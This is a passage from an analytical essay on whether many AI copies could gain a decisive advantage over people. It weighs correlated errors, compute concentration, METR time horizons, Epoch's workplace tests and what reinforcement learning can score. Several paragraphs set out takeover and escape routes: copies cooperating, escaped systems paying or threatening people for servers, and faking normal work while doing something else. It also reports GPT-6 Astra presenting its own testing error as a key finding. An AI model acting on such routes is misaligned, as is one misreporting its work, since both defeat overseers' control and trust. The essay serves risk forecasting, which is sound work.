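Karnofsky assumes that the copies cooperate against people, and leaves the reasons for other posts. This is a large assumption for characters, because one network can play both a burglar and a security guard, and its users can give different copies opposing instructions. But post-training gives the Assistant preferences that also affect other text the network writes, such as which result it writes for a coin toss. If those preferences included gaining power, many copies might act on them without recruiting each other.

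Copies also tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose that many advisers each estimate whether a plan will work, and that any two advisers' errors have a correlation of *ρ*. Averaging *n* estimates is then only as good as averaging

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*)

independent ones. If *ρ* is 0.1, a thousand copies are worth 9.9 independent advisers, and 300 million copies are worth 10. This is a severe limit on judgment but hardly affects labor, because 300 million copies can still inspect 300 million different pieces of software. Shared errors also help defenders, who could use a trick that fools one copy against all the others.

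Other limits are physical. Suppose a weapons program would take people ten years, including two years of construction and laboratory tests that nobody can hurry. Unlimited copies could cut the thinking time to almost nothing, but the program would still take two years. The copies also run on computers that people can switch off. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China, so two governments could in principle shut down most of it.

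Karnofsky replies that the copies could persuade, pay or threaten people to rent servers for them, or could fake normal work on a company's own machines while doing something else. Keeping the number of AIs small would not remove the problem either, because a single escaped system could make money, rent computers and copy itself. These replies are plausible, but hiding a large operation for years takes good planning. The argument from numbers therefore still depends on some of the skill it was meant to make unnecessary, at least until the copies have a secure base.

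The most important objection is that defenders will have AI too. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), about the use of AI agents inside the company, lists building defenses against increasingly capable AI as one reason to automate research. If all the copies are equally capable and only 1% of them turn against people, honest copies outnumber them 99 to 1. Karnofsky answers that a balance of power among companies and countries doesn't help if the AIs on every side cooperate with each other. So the main question is what share of the AIs would change sides together, and we can infer little about that from their total number.

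Defenders who outnumber an attacker may still fail to stop it. In a controlled test that Bogaart and colleagues describe, GLM 5.3, a model that anyone can download, broke into six versions of the Firefox browser at a cost of about $1,000 each. It found the flaws by studying security fixes that had not yet reached users. An attacker needs one working exploit, while the defenders have to update more than 200 million people's browsers.

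If the ceiling claim were true, a lone genius could not gain a decisive advantage, but a large coalition of ordinary talents still might. People would also have more time, because a coalition needs hardware, money and many successful pieces of work, most of which leave traces.

### How long a task agents can complete

The usual measure of sustained work is the time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced. Researchers at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, timed human experts on a range of tasks and recorded which tasks each model completed. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, where length is how long the task takes a human expert, not the model.

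At the start of 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest measured horizon, about five hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, predicted in January that the record would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, Opus 4.6 scored about 12 hours, although the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because METR had so few tasks hard enough for it.

On November 20, METR published a new version with longer and more open-ended tasks, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If that continued, it would grow from 40 hours to 2,000 hours, a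 working year, in about 20 months, by the middle of 2028.

The trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than the individual horizons. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (2026), the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% however he handled the uncertainty in human completion times. The horizons could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3, equivalent to about four months of progress. Faisal notes that most of the human completion times in the new set are estimates.

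Equal multiples of a time horizon may not be equally hard to achieve, either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that between about 2 and 30 minutes, tasks that take people longer are hardly any harder for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

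The larger doubt is whether these tasks resemble real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on METR's chart with data that OpenAI and Google published on their own employees' use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the real tasks were about 16 minutes long at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and 9 minutes at Google. The chart-based estimates were 33 and 41 times as long. Naam is an investor, not a tester of AI systems, and employees may hand over their messiest problems, but the gap is too large to ignore. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so at METR's rate, AI's performance on real work would be 18 months behind the chart. Naam thinks the delay is longer, because the gap has been growing.

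### Paid projects and office work

The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests agents on freelance projects that professionals were paid to complete. It measures how often the agent's result is at least as good as the professional's. At first, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. Agents have improved a great deal since then, as the time horizons show, so we can infer little about current models from this figure.

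Even a high score would not show that an agent could carry out a long plan, because these projects are separate and each comes with a client's brief, while a long plan requires joining many pieces of work. If a plan needed five such projects to succeed in a row, without retries, an agent with a 40% chance at each would complete it about 1% of the time. An agent that could recognize its failures and try again would do far better.

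Epoch AI's tests suggest that models are still poor at recognizing their own mistakes. The group gave models tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and planning research, and marked the results as it would an employee's. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in October the two best models met 65% of the requirements on average. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing so few tokens that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models.

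The following month, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models, including the two that lead Epoch's index of benchmark scores, met the standard for staff on any task.

"None on any task" understates Fable 5.1's ability, because Epoch had already removed a chart-making task that it could usually do on the first try. Correcting a report that meets most of the requirements may also be faster than writing one from scratch. But a plan against human opposition would have no editor to correct its remaining errors, and a planner that mistakes its own error for a discovery would be easy to defeat.

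AI systems' results on AI research are similarly uneven. OpenAI wrote in September that it had built an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still choose the priorities and judge the ideas. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that by November OpenAI's agents finished 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without help, but failed 75% of complex programming tasks involving the software that runs its models. For *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Owen and Bye asked agents to invent a training technique as good as one in a recent paper that the models had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human technique's improvement, despite thousands of dollars' worth of experiments.

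Planning improves quickly where agents can practice. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that in six months, the best models went from struggling to win *Slay the Spire*, a strategy video game in which early choices affect much later fights, to winning over 90% of their runs. The models played at the lowest difficulty, and the game has fixed rules and no human opponent.

### Why mathematics may run ahead of strategy

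AI systems have solved famous mathematical problems but still can't write a research plan that Epoch would accept. METR found the same contrast in its November tests. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

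Reinforcement learning needs a score for each attempt, and scores are much easier to get in some subjects than in others. A computer that checks a proof in one minute can score more than 500,000 attempts a year. A plan to win an election or a war may take years to produce one result, which also depends on luck. By the usual statistical standards, telling a plan that works 60% of the time from one that works 50% of the time takes nearly 400 attempts at each. A war can't be repeated that many times, and opponents change their behavior after losing to a plan.

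*The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) argues that training inside a data center won't make AI superhuman at most things, because the training data are too limited. Programs and proofs are made of text, so the data contain the work itself. For running a company or negotiating with a militia, the data mostly contain descriptions and advice, which Reed compares to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. He argues that simulations can't fill the gap because they would need information about people's preferences that doesn't exist until those people make real choices. He thinks superintelligence is possible but will depend on slow and expensive use of AI throughout the economy.

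Reed's argument is strong for skills that depend on how particular people react, but weaker as a forecast of delay, because AI is already used in such work. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, interactive AI agents at Anthropic worked six times as many hours as employees, and that staff who used AI closed more sales and processed more contracts. Whether each sale was won or lost could be used as a score in training. It is also uncertain how far skill carries over from checkable subjects, since it doesn't carry over completely even between two of them. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra set a record on Epoch's mathematics index but came behind Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering.

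Most of the abilities on Bostrom's list have a part that a program can score quickly and a part that only time can.

| Ability | Quick to score | Slow to score |
|---|---|---|
| Improving its own intelligence | Whether a change raises a test score | Whether a new line of research pays off |
| Planning strategy | Who wins a game or simulated conflict | Who wins a real struggle for power |
| Manipulating people | Whether someone agrees by the end of a conversation | Whether an ally stays loyal under pressure |
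| Hacking | Whether an exploit works | Whether a break-in stays hidden for a year |
| Developing technology | How a design performs in simulation | How it performs in a factory or a battle |
| Making money | The profit on a trade | The success of a company |

Training should improve the abilities in the middle column first. A system could then be superhuman at several parts of a takeover but still unable to judge whether the whole plan would work. Such a system could do great harm, for instance by hacking, without being close to a decisive advantage.

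### When danger would arise on each account

If characters never exceed the ability of a skilled individual, a decisive advantage would require agents that can do most remote work without correction, hundreds of millions of copies, and cooperation among a large share of them. The Epoch results show that the first condition does not yet hold. Once it does, the second could follow within a few years, since developers are already building the hardware for other purposes. This is the slowest and most visible route. The first warning sign would be agents that, without supervision, earn more than their computing costs and spend the surplus on running more agents. FrontierML, a test that Clark (2026) describes in *Import AI 481*, shows a mild precursor. Agents get $10, $50 or $200 to spend on training a model, and stronger agents reliably produce better models when they have more money. People still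 provide the money and choose the task.

We might not notice the change at once, because people already read only part of what agents write. Wilmers and colleagues found that even non-technical employees at Anthropic would need half their working week to read all their agents' output. Karnofsky expects some warning signs but doubts they would be enough, because people in revolutions can go from waiting to fighting very quickly once they see a chance of success.

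If pooling many people's knowledge makes characters more capable than individual people, danger could come earlier and with fewer copies. One character could combine the knowledge of a virologist, a logistics manager and a lawyer. But pooling can only bring together what people know, and no author in the data has ever taken over the world, so the character might understand each part of a plan very well and still share everyone's misconceptions about the whole. The first sign to expect is a single agent completing practical projects that now require a team from several professions, and doing them as well as the team would. AI systems already combine techniques from distant fields in mathematics, but models still fail Epoch's tasks, which are far smaller than these practical projects.

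If reinforcement learning can raise ability without limit, the date depends on when training can improve strategic ability. That could happen soon if skill at checkable tasks carries over, or if AI systems that are good at AI research find ways to learn from much less feedback. It could take decades if Reed is right. Danger could arrive most suddenly on this account, because one system with few copies might be enough, as in Bostrom's scenario. The first warning sign would be rapid improvement on judgment tasks the model wasn't trained on. METR's test-design task may already offer a hint of this. A year ago every model was "clearly below the bar", and Opus 5.5 is now "borderline above the bar", according to Newsroom America. However, the set contains too few such tasks to establish a trend.

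Outsiders might also see that sign late. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Newsroom America reports that it found a possible doubling of the pace of progress. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence behind them, and researchers at both organizations were very unsure how to interpret what they had seen. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes that developers regularly publish how much of their AI research is done by AI, how well they oversee their agents and how they divide their computing power. For this account, a sharp rise in AI's share of the research without an improvement in oversight would be a useful warning.

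Finally, the ability might not belong to a character. The real date would then be much the same as under unlimited reinforcement learning, but it would *seem* later, because most tests give the Assistant tasks and measure what it does. People would also be worse at predicting which abilities come next. Time horizons rest on the assumption that tasks which take people longer are harder for AI, and there would be less support for this if the planner did not work like anyone in the data.

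The earliest sign would be a system that achieves more when working alone than its Assistant can reproduce or explain in any role. For example, testers could have the Assistant write a plan for a long task, have a second copy of the model follow that plan exactly, and let a third copy do the task its own way. If the third copy kept outperforming the second by a widening margin, some of the planning would be missing from what the Assistant writes. A small margin would prove little, because people also do better when they can change a plan as they go.
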